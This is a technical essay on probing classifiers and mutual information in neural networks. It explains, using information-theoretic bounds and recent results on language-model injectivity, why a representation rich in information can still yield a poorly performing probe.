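# Why high mutual information between a representation and a concept does not guarantee an accurate probe

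## What a probe does, what mutual information measures, and how the two are related

A neural network processes its input layer by layer to produce an output, and each layer along the way produces a list of numbers called activations. Researchers use probing to find out what information these activations contain. They choose one place in the network, record the activations there for many inputs, and train a small separate model, called a probe, to predict some property of each input from those activations alone. The vector of activations for one input is called the representation, R, and the property is called the concept, C.

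Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, proposed using linear classifiers as probes and compared them to thermometers because they take readings at many points without changing the network. Language researchers had already been doing much the same thing without using the name, and Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, dates perhaps the first such studies to 2015. Linear probes are now a standard tool. According to *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026), people also increasingly use them for safety, to monitor a model's activations for signs of toxicity, untruthfulness or deception.

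### A probe for questions

Suppose a researcher wants to probe a language model for the concept "the text is a question". She collects some texts, half of them questions, and labels the questions 1 and the rest 0. She runs each text through the model and saves the hidden state, which is the activation vector at one layer, after the last word. In a mid-sized model this vector has a few thousand entries. She doesn't change the model's weights, so the representations stay frozen while the probe is trained.

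Her probe is a logistic regression. It multiplies each entry of the vector r by a weight, adds the products and a constant b, and squashes the total into a probability:

q(C = 1 | r) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·r + b)))

Training adjusts w and b until the probabilities fit the labels as well as they can. The probe divides the space of activation vectors with one flat boundary, ideally separating the questions from the other inputs. A probe family is the set of functions that a probe can become. Here the family contains every logistic regression on R; a richer family might contain small neural networks with one or two hidden layers.

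In *PoolBench*, Agarwal (2026) trained logistic probes for 17 concepts on three open-weight models, including Llama-3.1-8B. Each concept had 700 positive and 700 negative passages for training, and 300 of each for testing.

If the probe for questions does badly on new texts, the model may still represent whether a text is a question. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, lists the inference from low probe accuracy to "not encoded" among the inappropriate uses of probing. Researchers have made this kind of inference in print. Belinkov quotes Hupkes and colleagues, who wrote that low accuracy "suggests this information is not represented in the hidden state". Adi and colleagues were more careful, and allowed that the property might be there in a form of no practical use.

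A well-known case shows how the inference goes wrong. Researchers trained a network on move sequences from the board game Othello and then tried to read the state of each square from its activations. As *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) recounts, linear probes had high error rates, so a sceptic could doubt that the network represented the board at all. Probes with a hidden layer brought the error as low as 1.7%, and linear probes later succeeded too.

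The same mistake can do harm in an audit. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (Hai and Li, 2026) describes an auditor who checks a model for gender bias with a logistic probe. The probe is scored by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. The probe scores 1.0 on pairs like "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor", 0.70 on a realistic corpus where about 70% of sentences mention no demographic attribute, and 0.55 on a set of a hundred sentences with even sparser markers. The model is the same in all three tests. Part of the drop is real, because neutral sentences contain no demographic cues for any probe to use, but an auditor who took the 0.55 as evidence that the model is unbiased would be misreading the result of a weak test.

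### Entropy, information and loss

To say how much a representation carries, apart from how well some probe reads it, one needs a measure that mentions no probe. Information theory has one, and it starts from uncertainty. The entropy of the concept is

H(C) = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c),

where the sum runs over the possible labels. If half of all texts are questions, H(C) is 1 bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin. If one text in ten is a question, H(C) falls to 0.47 bits, because "no" is already a good guess. (With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and 1 bit is 0.693 nats. Machine-learning software usually reports losses in nats, so it pays to check before subtracting one figure from another.)

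Now let someone see the representation. Among all inputs with the representation r, some fraction are questions; write p(c|r) for the true proportions. The conditional entropy is the uncertainty that remains, on average, once R is known:

H(C|R) = average over r of −Σ p(c|r) log₂ p(c|r).

Mutual information is the difference between the two:

I(C;R) = H(C) − H(C|R).

The mutual information I(C;R) ranges from zero, when the representation R and the label C are independent, to H(C), when R always determines C. Suppose C is binary with balanced labels, and the vector determines the label for half of the texts but leaves both labels equally likely for the other half. Then H(C|R) and I(C;R) are both 0.5 bits.

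These definitions take the proportions p(c|r) as given. They don't depend on what kind of function could compute those proportions from the vector r, or how many examples it would take to learn that function. Mutual information measures how much an ideal reader, who knows the full distribution and has unlimited computing power, could learn about c from r.

A real probe has only its own probabilities q(c|r), and the usual measure of their quality is cross-entropy, also known as log loss:

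cross-entropy = average of −log₂ q(C|R),

with the average taken over inputs and their true labels. A probe that gives the true label a probability of 0.99 pays 0.014 bits. At 0.5 it pays 1 bit, and at 0.01 it pays 6.6 bits, so confident mistakes are expensive.

The last ingredient is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities lies from another:

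KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(c) log₂ (p(c) / q(c)).

The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when p and q agree. For example, if 90% of the texts with a certain representation are questions and the probe assigns a probability of 0.6 to such a text being a question, the divergence is 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.4), or about 0.33 bits.

### The identity that links them

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, proposed that probing is at bottom an attempt to estimate I(C;R). In the same year Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, rearranged that group's formulas into an identity for the probe's loss. The derivation takes three lines. Start with the cross-entropy, then multiply and divide by the true probability p(C|R) inside the logarithm:

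average of −log₂ q(C|R)

= average of −log₂ p(C|R) + average of log₂ (p(C|R) / q(C|R))

= H(C|R) + average KL(p(C|R) ‖ q(C|R)).

Since H(C|R) is H(C) − I(C;R), this gives

cross-entropy = H(C) − I(C;R) + average KL(p(C|R) ‖ q(C|R)).

The last example confirms this at a single point. Where 90% of the texts are questions, the remaining uncertainty is 0.47 bits, and the probe's output of 0.6 adds 0.33 bits. Computing the probe's cross-entropy there directly from the definition gives 0.80 bits, which is the sum of the two.

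The identity holds for averages over the true distribution, which in practice are estimated on data the probe was not trained on. A probe can memorise the labels in its training set and reach a training loss below H(C|R), or even zero if it has enough free parameters. That loss then cannot be used to estimate I(C;R).

H(C) depends only on the labels. I(C;R) depends on the labels and the network, and no probe's loss can fall below H(C|R) = H(C) − I(C;R). The KL term depends also on the probe, and a high I(C;R) does not limit it. Suppose a representation fully determines a balanced binary concept, so that I(C;R) is 1 bit, but the probe has learned nothing and predicts 0.5 for every text. Its loss is H(C) − I(C;R) + KL = 1 − 1 + 1 = 1 bit, which is the lowest loss possible without the representation. For any probe that always predicts the concept's base rate, the KL term equals I(C;R), so it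 grows with the amount of information the probe fails to use. An overconfident probe can have an even higher loss, because the KL term has no upper bound.

Drop the KL term, which cannot be negative, and the identity becomes an inequality:

I(C;R) ≥ H(C) − cross-entropy.

A probe's gain over the base rate is therefore a lower bound on the information in the representation, provided that the test set is large enough to measure the loss well. *From Representation to Readout* (2026) uses this kind of gain to estimate how much information a language model's layers contain about the next word, comparing a linear probe's cross-entropy with that of a baseline without access to the activations. A good probe shows that the information is present, but a bad probe only gives a lower bound at or near zero, and the representation could still contain much more.

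Zhu and Rudzicz were concerned with the opposite case, a low loss, which can come from a rich representation or from a probe that has itself learned the task well. The field argued for some time over whether those explanations are really different. The ambiguity is plainer for a high loss. Either I(C;R) is small or the KL term is large, and we can't tell which from the loss alone. If we already have a trustworthy estimate that I(C;R) is high, the high loss must come from the KL term.

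### Scrambling keeps the information and ruins the probe

Mutual information obeys a theorem called the data-processing inequality. If someone computes R′ from R, without any further access to the concept, then

I(C;R′) ≤ I(C;R).

Computation can preserve or lose information about C, but it cannot create any. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph that may or may not contain a lion. Whether it does is at most one bit of information, and an image classifier can get that information only from the pixels. Each later layer uses only what earlier layers pass on, so no layer can contain more information about the lion than the photograph does.

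Yet probes usually do better on deeper layers. In a small, untrained digit-recognition network, Alain and Bengio found that the probe's test error fell from 8% to 2% across the layers. Layers with random weights cannot have added information about which digit was in the picture, but they rearranged the pixels into a form that a linear probe could use more easily. In ResNet-50, a trained image classifier, the probe's error fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block. This result is weaker evidence because it exaggerates the advantage of deep layers. To keep the probes small, Alain and Bengio pooled each channel over the whole picture, which left the input probe with three numbers per image.

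Choi, Jung and Watanabe (2023), in *Understanding Probe Behaviors through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, found the same pattern in a 24-layer speech model. They used a linear probe's loss to estimate the mutual information between each layer and the spoken word. The estimate rose towards the middle layers and then fell, although the true mutual information cannot increase with depth. When they used all the remaining layers of the model as the probe, the estimates were higher, which suggests that the early layers already contained the information in a form that the linear probe missed.

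Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, keep a separate vector for each token (a word or piece of a word) and move information between these vectors from layer to layer. The inequality applies to all of a layer's vectors taken together, not to each one separately. The last token's vector can hold more information about the concept at layer 20 than at layer 10, because it has received information from other tokens' vectors in between.

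Applying the inequality twice shows that an invertible map preserves mutual information, however much it rearranges the activations. Let f be an invertible map, one that a second computation can undo exactly, and let R′ = f(R). R′ is computed from R, so I(C;R′) cannot exceed I(C;R). R can also be computed from R′, so I(C;R) cannot exceed I(C;R′), and the two must be equal.

Unlike mutual information, a probe's accuracy can change under an invertible transformation. Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues (2019) tested this in *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning*, using the top halves of handwritten digits. A linear classifier on the raw pixels identified the digit correctly about 85% of the time, and simple neural networks about 94%. The researchers then built an encoder that was invertible by design and trained it adversarially to make linear classification harder.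 The encoder began close to the identity map, so a linear classifier on its output initially matched the accuracy of one on raw pixels. As training continued, linear classifiers newly fitted to the output became less accurate, although the output still determined every pixel. The researchers also note that PNG compression is lossless, but a linear classifier would probably do worse on an image's compressed bits than on its pixels.

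If f is an invertible linear map, such as a rotation, the best logistic regression on f(R) is as good as the best one on R, because its weights can compensate for the map. An invertible f can make the concept inaccessible to a linear probe only if f is nonlinear. A probe family flexible enough to undo f can still recover the concept, though learning to do so may take more examples than are available.

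### Three places where a probe can lose

A probe's excess loss is the amount by which its cross-entropy on new data exceeds H(C|R). By the identity, the excess loss equals the average KL term, so it includes everything the probe fails to extract from the representation. Its size alone is not enough to identify the cause, which requires splitting the excess loss into components.

Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, give a decomposition that applies to any learned predictor. Under log loss the best conceivable predictor is the true p(C|R), with a loss of H(C|R). Between it and the probe that a researcher ends up with stand two others: the member of the probe family with the lowest loss on the true distribution, and the member that fits the training sample best. Write L for a predictor's average loss on new data. Then

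- approximation error = L(best in the family) − H(C|R)
- estimation error = L(best fit to the sample) − L(best in the family)
- optimisation error = L(probe actually obtained) − L(best fit to the sample)

The three errors sum to the excess loss because the intermediate terms cancel. Approximation error is the excess loss the family would still have with unlimited data and perfect training. Estimation error is the extra loss from using a finite sample to choose a member of the family, and Bottou and Bousquet average it over the random draw of that sample. Optimisation error is the change in loss when training stops somewhere other than the best fit to the sample. It can be negative, since a run that stops early sometimes generalises better than the best fit. Usable information, or V-information, is the reduction in uncertainty that the best member of a family V achieves.

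Pimentel and colleagues call the entire KL term the "expected estimation error", but estimation error in Bottou and Bousquet's sense is only one part of it.

Agarwal's benchmark describes five concepts, among them hedging and causation, as "representation-limited", but the terms defined above make that claim look less secure. The logistic probe scored near chance on these concepts, and a small neural network overfitted and scored lower still, which Agarwal took as confirmation. Agarwal had made the negative passages by removing or replacing the telltale words in the positive ones, so the text itself very nearly determines the label. I(C;R) should therefore be close to its maximum of 1 bit, unless passages with different labels end up at the same vector. If they do not, nearly all of the loss is excess loss. The neural network's overfitting is a symptom of estimation error, since it had only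 1,400 passages to learn from, and we don't know how well the same network would have scored with a hundred times as many.

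## Working out the best accuracy a given amount of information allows

Mutual information is measured in bits and a probe's performance is usually measured as accuracy, so judging whether a probe falls short requires knowing what accuracy the bits allow. The benchmark is the Bayes error, the lowest error rate that any classifier could reach from the representation. A classifier reaches it by predicting the most common label for each value of r under the true proportions p(c|r). If 90% of the texts that share a value of r are questions, it predicts "question" and is wrong for 10% of them.

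Two old inequalities confine the Bayes error to a range, but no formula gives its exact value from I(C;R), because two representations with the same mutual information can have different Bayes errors. Both inequalities use the conditional entropy, H(C|R) = H(C) − I(C;R), so the first step is to subtract the mutual information from the entropy of the labels.

### The least possible error

Robert Fano set out the first inequality in 1952, in notes for a course at MIT. Let C have M possible labels, and let Ĉ be a classifier's guess from R, which is wrong with probability e. Then

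H(C|R) ≤ h(e) + e log₂(M − 1),

where h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e) is the entropy of a yes/no event with probability e. Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, give the intuition. Someone who knows the guess and wants the true label can first ask whether the guess is right, which resolves at most h(e) bits. If it is wrong, M − 1 labels remain, and settling among them takes at most log₂(M − 1) bits. That second question comes up only a fraction e of the time.

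For the proof, let E be 1 when the guess is wrong and 0 when it is right. Since C and Ĉ together determine E,

H(C|Ĉ) = H(C,E|Ĉ) = H(E|Ĉ) + H(C|E,Ĉ).

H(E|Ĉ) is at most H(E) = h(e), because knowing the guess cannot increase the average uncertainty about E. The remaining uncertainty about C is zero when the guess is right and at most log₂(M − 1) when it is wrong, so its average, H(C|E,Ĉ), is at most e log₂(M − 1). The classifier computes Ĉ from R, so by the data-processing inequality H(C|R) cannot exceed H(C|Ĉ).

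For a yes/no concept, M is 2, so the last term is zero and the inequality becomes h(e) ≥ H(C|R), which can be solved for e numerically. Textbooks often print a simpler version for equally likely labels, e ≥ 1 − (I(C;R) + 1)/log₂ M. Scarlett and Cevher warn against using this version with two labels, where the right-hand side is never above zero.

### The most an ideal classifier can err

Fano's inequality holds for every classifier, including terrible ones, so it puts no ceiling on the error. A ceiling exists only for the ideal classifier. Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, proved that

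Bayes error ≤ H(C|R)/2,

with the entropy in bits. Others had found versions of it earlier, and Hu and Xing (2012), in *Analytical Bounds between Entropy and Error Probability in Binary Classifications*, trace it back to Kovalevskij in 1965.

For a yes/no concept, let p be the proportion of inputs with representation r that have the label "yes". The ideal classifier's error on these inputs is the smaller of p and 1 − p, and the remaining entropy is h(p) bits. The entropy curve rises from 0 at p = 0 to 1 at p = ½, then falls back to 0 at p = 1. Twice the error has the same values at those three points, with straight lines between them. Because h is concave, it never falls below those lines, so 2 × error ≤ h(p) at every r. Averaging over r shows that the ideal classifier's overall error is at most half the average remaining entropy.

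Hellman and Raviv extended the bound to any number of labels by induction. They merge the most probable label with one other label. The ideal classifier errs if the true label is outside the merged pair or is the less probable member of it. The entropy likewise splits into the uncertainty about the merged labels and the uncertainty within the pair, and the bound already holds for each part.

### What the bits buy for a yes/no concept

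For a balanced yes/no concept, where H(C) is 1 bit, the two inequalities give these ranges for the accuracy of a perfect probe:

| I(C;R) in bits | Lowest it can be | Highest it can be |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 99.5% | 99.9% |
| 0.9 | 95% | 98.7% |
| 0.75 | 87.5% | 95.8% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 89% |
| 0.25 | 62.5% | 79% |
| 0.1 | 55% | 68% |

Suppose the probe for questions gets 78% on new texts. If the representation contains 0.9 bits about the concept, the best possible probe would get at least 95%, so this one is at least 17 points worse. If the representation contains 0.5 bits, 78% might be the best any probe could do.

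Some representations reach each end of these ranges. The earlier example of a vector that determines the label for only half of the texts, and so carries 0.5 bits, is at the low end. The ideal classifier is right on every text in that half and on 50% of the rest, for an overall accuracy of 75%. A vector at the high end contains the label for every text, but with each label flipped at random 11% of the time. The remaining entropy is h(0.11), or 0.5 bits, so this vector also carries 0.5 bits, and predicting the label it contains gives 89% accuracy. The same two constructions work for any amount of information. With 0.9 bits, a representation that reveals the label for 90% of texts allows 95% accuracy, and one that flips 1.3% of the labels allows 98.7%.

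The best achievable accuracy therefore depends on how the uncertainty is spread across inputs, as well as on the number of bits. Uncertainty concentrated on a few inputs whose labels can't be predicted lowers accuracy more than the same amount spread evenly over all inputs, because slight uncertainty about an input never changes which label is the best guess.

Hu and Xing derive a tighter ceiling on error, but it applies to H(C|Ĉ), the entropy that remains given a classifier's yes/no output. For information about the representation itself, the Hellman–Raviv ceiling is the right one. With balanced labels and a 25% error, Hu and Xing's formula requires at least 0.69 bits of remaining entropy, while the half-revealing representation has only 0.5. The representation can have less because its vector can also signal "can't tell", which a yes/no output cannot do.

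### More information can mean a lower best accuracy

Since the ranges overlap, the representation with more information can have the larger Bayes error. Frénay, Doquire and Verleysen (2013), in *Theoretical and empirical study on the potential inadequacy of mutual information*, give an example with two medical tests for a condition that half of the patients have. Test A is moderately reliable whatever its result. It carries 0.167 bits, and the best classifier that uses it errs 26.5% of the time. Test B is almost conclusive when positive but weak when negative. It carries 0.217 bits, yet the best classifier that uses it errs 31.4% of the time. Thomson and Kristan (2005), in *Quantifying Stimulus Discriminability*, had made the same point about measuring how well sensory responses distinguish stimuli, and preferred to analyse an ideal observer's performance directly.

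Ranking a network's layers by mutual information usually gives the same order as ranking them by probe accuracy. Frénay and colleagues tested how often the order reverses by generating a million pairs of artificial features at each of three levels of difficulty, all with balanced yes/no labels. The more informative feature had the higher Bayes error in 0.6% to 4.6% of pairs. Even at the worst level, 95% of these reversals involved a difference of less than 4.3 points of accuracy, and they occurred mainly between features that were already close in both mutual information and Bayes error. The order is certain only when the Hellman–Raviv upper bound on one representation's error is below the Fano lower bound on the other's. For balanced yes/no concepts, the range between the two bounds at a given mutual information is widest, about 16 points, at around 0.28 bits, so small differences in mutual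 information are least reliable at middling values.

### Concepts with many labels

A concept C with 1,024 equally likely values, such as which of 1,024 topics a text is about, has an entropy H(C) of 10 bits. If a representation carries 8 bits of information about C, or 80% of the total, 2 bits of uncertainty remain, which is the entropy of a choice among four equally likely candidates. If the representation always narrows the topic down to four such candidates, a perfect probe is right 25% of the time.

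The Hellman–Raviv bound limits the error to half the remaining bits, so with 2 bits remaining it allows an error of 100% and is no use here. Feder and Merhav (1994), in *Relations Between Entropy and Error Probability*, found the exact maximum error for any number of labels. The worst case leaves i equally likely candidates for some inputs and i + 1 for the others. When log₂ i bits remain, every input has i candidates and the error is (i − 1)/i. For 2 bits that is 75%, so the best possible probe is at least 25% accurate.

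At the upper end, solving Fano's inequality for M = 1,024 gives an error of at least 14%, so accuracy is at most 86%. A representation reaches this limit only if it indicates the right topic 86% of the time and otherwise one of the other 1,023 at random. With eight of the ten bits, then, the best possible accuracy can be anywhere from 25% to 86%. A researcher can tell which case applies by scoring the probe's top four guesses as well as its first. In the four-candidate case, a perfect probe's top four would always include the right topic.

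### Rare concepts

Now suppose the concept is present in 1% of inputs. H(C) is then about 0.08 bits, and no representation can contain more information than that about the concept. A reported 0.5 bits would have to come from a mistake, perhaps in the units or the estimator, or from data with a different base rate. But 0.06 bits, which would be negligible for a balanced concept, is about three quarters of the maximum here.

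Accuracy is also misleading when a concept is rare. If only 1% of inputs contain the concept, a probe that always predicts "no" is 99% accurate. Hu and Xing note that the mutual information between such a probe's output and the label is zero, and that the Bayes error can never exceed the share of the rarer class. For a yes/no concept, the Bayes error is therefore at most the smaller of that share and H(C|R)/2.

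A representation can carry a large share of the information about a concept without improving the best possible accuracy. Suppose a concept is present in 1% of inputs, and a representation flags 2% of inputs, including all those with the concept. Half of the flagged inputs then have the concept, so the remaining uncertainty is one bit on 2% of inputs, or 0.02 bits on average. I(C;R) is therefore 0.06 bits, out of a possible 0.08. But "no" is still at least as good a guess as "yes" for every input, so the best possible accuracy is 99%, the same as without the representation. *On the Potential Inadequacy of Mutual Information for Feature Selection*, by Frénay, Doquire and Verleysen, contains a less extreme case, in which the rarer of two classes makes up 31.6% of patients. One test provides 0.236 bits about the class, but the more common class remains the better guess whatever the result, so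 the error stays at 31.6%. Another test provides only 0.089 bits but reduces the error to 25.5%.

The flagging representation does far better on a balanced test set. If half of the inputs have the concept, the flag catches all of them and wrongly marks about 1% of the rest. The best accuracy is then 99.5%, against 50% for guessing, and the mutual information is 0.96 bits. Only the mix of inputs has changed. Mutual information and probe accuracy can therefore be compared only if both are measured on the same mix, and the mutual information means little unless divided by H(C) for that mix.

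### Log loss and accuracy measure different things

These conversions all concern accuracy, but the identity that relates a probe to I(C;R) uses its log loss. A probe's log loss can change while its accuracy stays the same, because accuracy depends only on which label gets the highest probability. Suppose a probe for a balanced concept is right on 95% of texts. If it assigns its chosen label a probability of 0.95 each time, its loss is 0.29 bits. If it assigns 0.9999, its loss is 0.66 bits. If it assigns 0.9999999, its loss is 1.16 bits, which is worse than the 1 bit it would get by predicting 0.5 for every text, so the probe appears to have found no information if it is judged by loss alone.

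Its accuracy gives better evidence. Fano's inequality, read backwards, turns an error rate into a lower bound on the information:

I(C;R) ≥ H(C) − h(e) − e log₂(M − 1).

For an error of 5% on a balanced yes/no concept, that is 1 − 0.29 = 0.71 bits, however absurd the probe's confidence.

Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, use a decomposition that separates the two problems. Write Q for the probability that the probe outputs for an input. Then

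cross-entropy = calibration error + H(C|Q).

The calibration error is the average KL divergence between the true proportions of labels among inputs with the same output and that output itself. It is zero if 70% of the inputs that get a probability of 0.7 really are questions. The second term, which they call the refinement error, is the uncertainty that would remain even if someone corrected the probabilities perfectly. Subtracting H(C|R) from both sides gives

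excess loss = calibration error + I(C;R) − I(C;Q).

The difference I(C;R) − I(C;Q) is information that the vector contains but the probe's output doesn't. In the example with 0.9999, calibration accounts for 0.38 of the 0.66 bits.

Calibration error is easy to remove. Temperature scaling multiplies the probe's log-odds by one constant, chosen to minimise the loss on held-out examples. As *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) explains, this map is increasing and reversible, so it doesn't change the refinement error, and any gain in expected log loss comes from calibration. It doesn't change the accuracy either. Berta and colleagues use the fall in loss after such a correction to estimate the calibration error, and the remaining loss to estimate the refinement error. A researcher who wants to compare a probe's loss with H(C|R) should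 recalibrate first, or she may mistake loss caused by overconfidence for a failure to extract information. Calibration error and refinement error also reach their minimums at different times in training, which affects the choice of checkpoint.

Probes on language models can be badly miscalibrated. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) tested linear probes that separate correct medical statements from incorrect ones, across 16 combinations of model and language style. The probes ranked the statements well, but the average gap between their predicted probabilities and the true frequencies was 0.341. Platt scaling, which fits a slope and an intercept to the probe's scores, reduced this gap to 0.135. Good calibration does not guarantee accuracy. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025), which used probes to estimate how far to trust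 language models that grade answers, found similar calibration in fine-tuned and untuned models whose accuracy differed.

Accuracy is an imperfect measure too, because it depends on the cutoff between "yes" and "no". In the medical study, the best cutoff for one model ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 depending on the style of language. At the usual cutoff of 0.5, a probe whose best cutoff is far from that value can score poorly even when it ranks nearly every positive example above the negatives. Choosing a new cutoff on held-out data fixes this without retraining.

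## Checking where a high mutual information figure comes from

The best accuracy a representation allows depends on its mutual information with the concept, and a figure for this comes from either a theorem or an estimate on a finite sample. A theorem can show that I(C;R) is at its maximum even for a network that has learned nothing, and a poor estimator can give 1 bit when the true value is zero. Either kind of figure may also describe something other than the vectors the probe reads.

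### When the figure follows from a theorem

Pimentel and colleagues, who proposed treating probing as an estimate of I(C;R), pointed out that we can often know its value in advance. They considered BERT, a language model that produces a vector for each word of a sentence, and assumed that no two words in context ever get exactly the same vector. This assumption seems mild because there are only countably many sentences but a continuum of possible vectors, so two words getting the same vector would be like drawing the same real number twice.

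Under this assumption, anyone with a table of every sentence and its vectors could look up the sentence from its vectors. The network is therefore an invertible map from the sentence S to all of its vectors R, so by the earlier argument about such maps, I(C;R) equals I(C;S) for every concept C. Pimentel and colleagues called the search for syntax in such vectors "nonsensical" if the aim is to measure information, because a perfect probe would measure only how much information sentences contain about their own grammar.

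Their uniqueness assumption was plausible but unproved until *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proved it for decoder-only transformers. In these models, which include GPT and Llama, a token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it. "Injective" means that different inputs always give different outputs. The proof covers the single vector at the last token, which is the one probes most often read.

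The proof takes two different prompts, s and s′. Write r(s;θ) for the last token's vector in a network with weights θ, and let

h(θ) = ‖r(s;θ) − r(s′;θ)‖².

The prompts collide exactly where h is zero. The network's operations are smooth enough to make h real-analytic, so a power series describes it around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, much as a curve has no area. A single choice of weights that separates the prompts rules out the first case, and one is easy to construct. If the prompts differ in their last token, the network can pass that token's embedding through. If they differ earlier, one attention head can copy the first differing token to the last position.

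Initial weights are drawn from a continuous distribution, so the probability that they are in a set with zero volume is zero. The vocabulary and context length are finite, so there are finitely many pairs of prompts, and their collision sets combined also have zero volume. A gradient descent step can stretch and bend the space of weights but, apart from exceptional points, it cannot flatten a region with volume into one without. So after any finite number of training steps, there are still no collisions, with probability one.

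Nikolaou and colleagues then looked for collisions in real models. They sampled 100,000 prompts from encyclopedia articles, web text and code, and compared the last-token vectors of every pair, about 5 billion comparisons. No pair came within their collision threshold of 0.000001. The smallest distances they found in four of the models were:

| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
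| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |

In a more demanding test on two models, they took the ten prompts whose vectors lay closest together, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared more than 343 billion pairs per model, again finding no collisions. The distances in the table grow with depth partly because the vectors themselves get longer. Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, found this lengthening in Llama and Qwen models, where the separation between the closest prompts stayed roughly level relative to the vectors' average length.

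### Recovering the prompt, and why a probe cannot do the same

If the vectors determine the prompt, it should be possible to recover the prompt from them. Nikolaou and colleagues did so with an algorithm called SIPIT. The first token's vector depends only on that token, so the algorithm runs the model on candidate tokens until the output matches the observed vector. It then keeps the matching token and repeats the search for each later position. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from the hidden states of GPT-2 Small, taking an average of 28 seconds per prompt.

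SIPIT needs the hidden states at every position because they let it check one token at a time. With a vocabulary of 50,000, a 20-token prompt takes at most a million trials, and SIPIT uses gradients to try the most likely candidates first. With only the last vector, it couldn't confirm the first token until the other nineteen were also in place, so an exhaustive search would have to cover about 10⁹⁴ whole prompts. Nikolaou and colleagues state that recovery from the last vector alone is possible in principle, but they leave an efficient method to future work.

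SIPIT also needs the model, because it runs the network for every trial. A probe has no access to the network's weights, usually receives one vector per text, and must be learned from labelled examples. SIPIT's success is therefore not evidence that a probe could succeed.

Even with every position and the full model, the share of prompts recovered depends on the search, although the hidden states contain the same information. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, tried a different search on GPT-2 with ten-token prompts. It recovered 66.9% of the prompts exactly at one setting and 97.5% when they doubled the number of steps and let it check 10,000 nearby tokens instead of 2,000. SIPIT recovered all of the prompts in their comparison.

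Badger (2026), in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, trained a neural network, the reader, to reconstruct a frozen language model's input from the last token's vector alone. For three pretrained models (BERT large, a one-billion-parameter Llama and a small Qwen), the reader recovered 35% to 40% of the tokens in 16-token inputs but only 5% to 6% in 512-token inputs. In a smaller transformer, training on next-word prediction made little difference: the reader recovered 5.0% of tokens from the trained network and 4.7% from an untrained one. When Badger trained the same kind of transformer specifically to preserve its input, the reader recovered 33.5%, so the reader could use information that came in a convenient form.

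Badger concludes that language models' vectors contain little information about their input. Its experiments don't contradict the injectivity theorem, because they measured how much a certain kind of reader could extract with a limited training budget, which is only a lower bound on mutual information. Badger also grants that these models almost certainly give each input in a dataset its own vector. Together, the two results describe a representation that has the maximum mutual information with its input, though a large trained network can extract very little of it.

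### What a guaranteed maximum is worth

Suppose the text determines the concept, as it does for "the text is a question" under a clear labelling rule. The last token's vector determines the text, so it also determines the label, and I(C;R) is at its maximum, H(C). This holds at every layer after the first attention step, in small and large models, before and after training. If people disagree about the labels of some texts, I(C;R) equals I(C;S), which is less than H(C) but still the same in all these cases.

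A network with random weights gets the same score, so a researcher cannot use this figure to choose a layer, compare two models, or show that training taught a model anything about questions.

The figure does help explain a failed probe. Nikolaou and colleagues argue that missing information is not why probes fail. The earlier doubt about Agarwal's "representation-limited" concepts depended on whether passages with different labels have different vectors. If the theorem applies to Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models in that benchmark, its last-token vectors for those passages differ, and missing information cannot explain a low score from a probe that reads them.

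### Rounding can merge vectors

The theorem treats activations as exact real numbers, with no minimum distance between them. Pimentel and colleagues set the question of precision aside in a footnote. But computers store activations in 16 bits or fewer, so two vectors that differ only in the hundredth decimal place become identical.

Von Strauss worked out when rounding is harmless. Let m be the smallest distance between any two vectors in a set, d the number of coordinates, and δ the gap between neighbouring rounded values. Rounding moves each coordinate by at most δ/2, so it moves a whole vector by at most √d × δ/2. Two vectors can meet only if their movements together cover the distance between them. No two vectors in the set collide, then, if

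δ < m / √d.

Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 coordinates, so √d is 64. For the prompts in the table above, the smallest last-layer distance is 0.620, so any rounding gap below about 0.01 guarantees no collisions. In the first layer, the gap would have to be below about 0.000016 to guarantee this. Coarser rounding may also cause no collisions, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

Von Strauss also rounded the activations of real models on prompts from a pool of 100,000 texts. No prompts collided at 16 or 8 bits. At 4 bits, which leaves only 16 levels per coordinate, 1,713 pairs collided in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mostly in the deeper layers. The rounding was crude because it used one scale per layer, wide enough to cover the largest activation, and a finer scheme might do better. Nikolaou and colleagues saw no collisions in models with 4-bit weights, but rounding the weights is milder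 because it produces a slightly different network that still computes its activations at higher precision. Saving activations in a compressed format rounds the activations themselves, as von Strauss did, so it can cause collisions, although a collision loses information about a concept only when the two texts have different labels.

Low precision also weakens the part of the proof about training. Von Strauss notes that the theorem does not cover gradient clipping or low-precision updates, both of which are common in practice. The collision tests are therefore better evidence about real models, and they include ordinary text.

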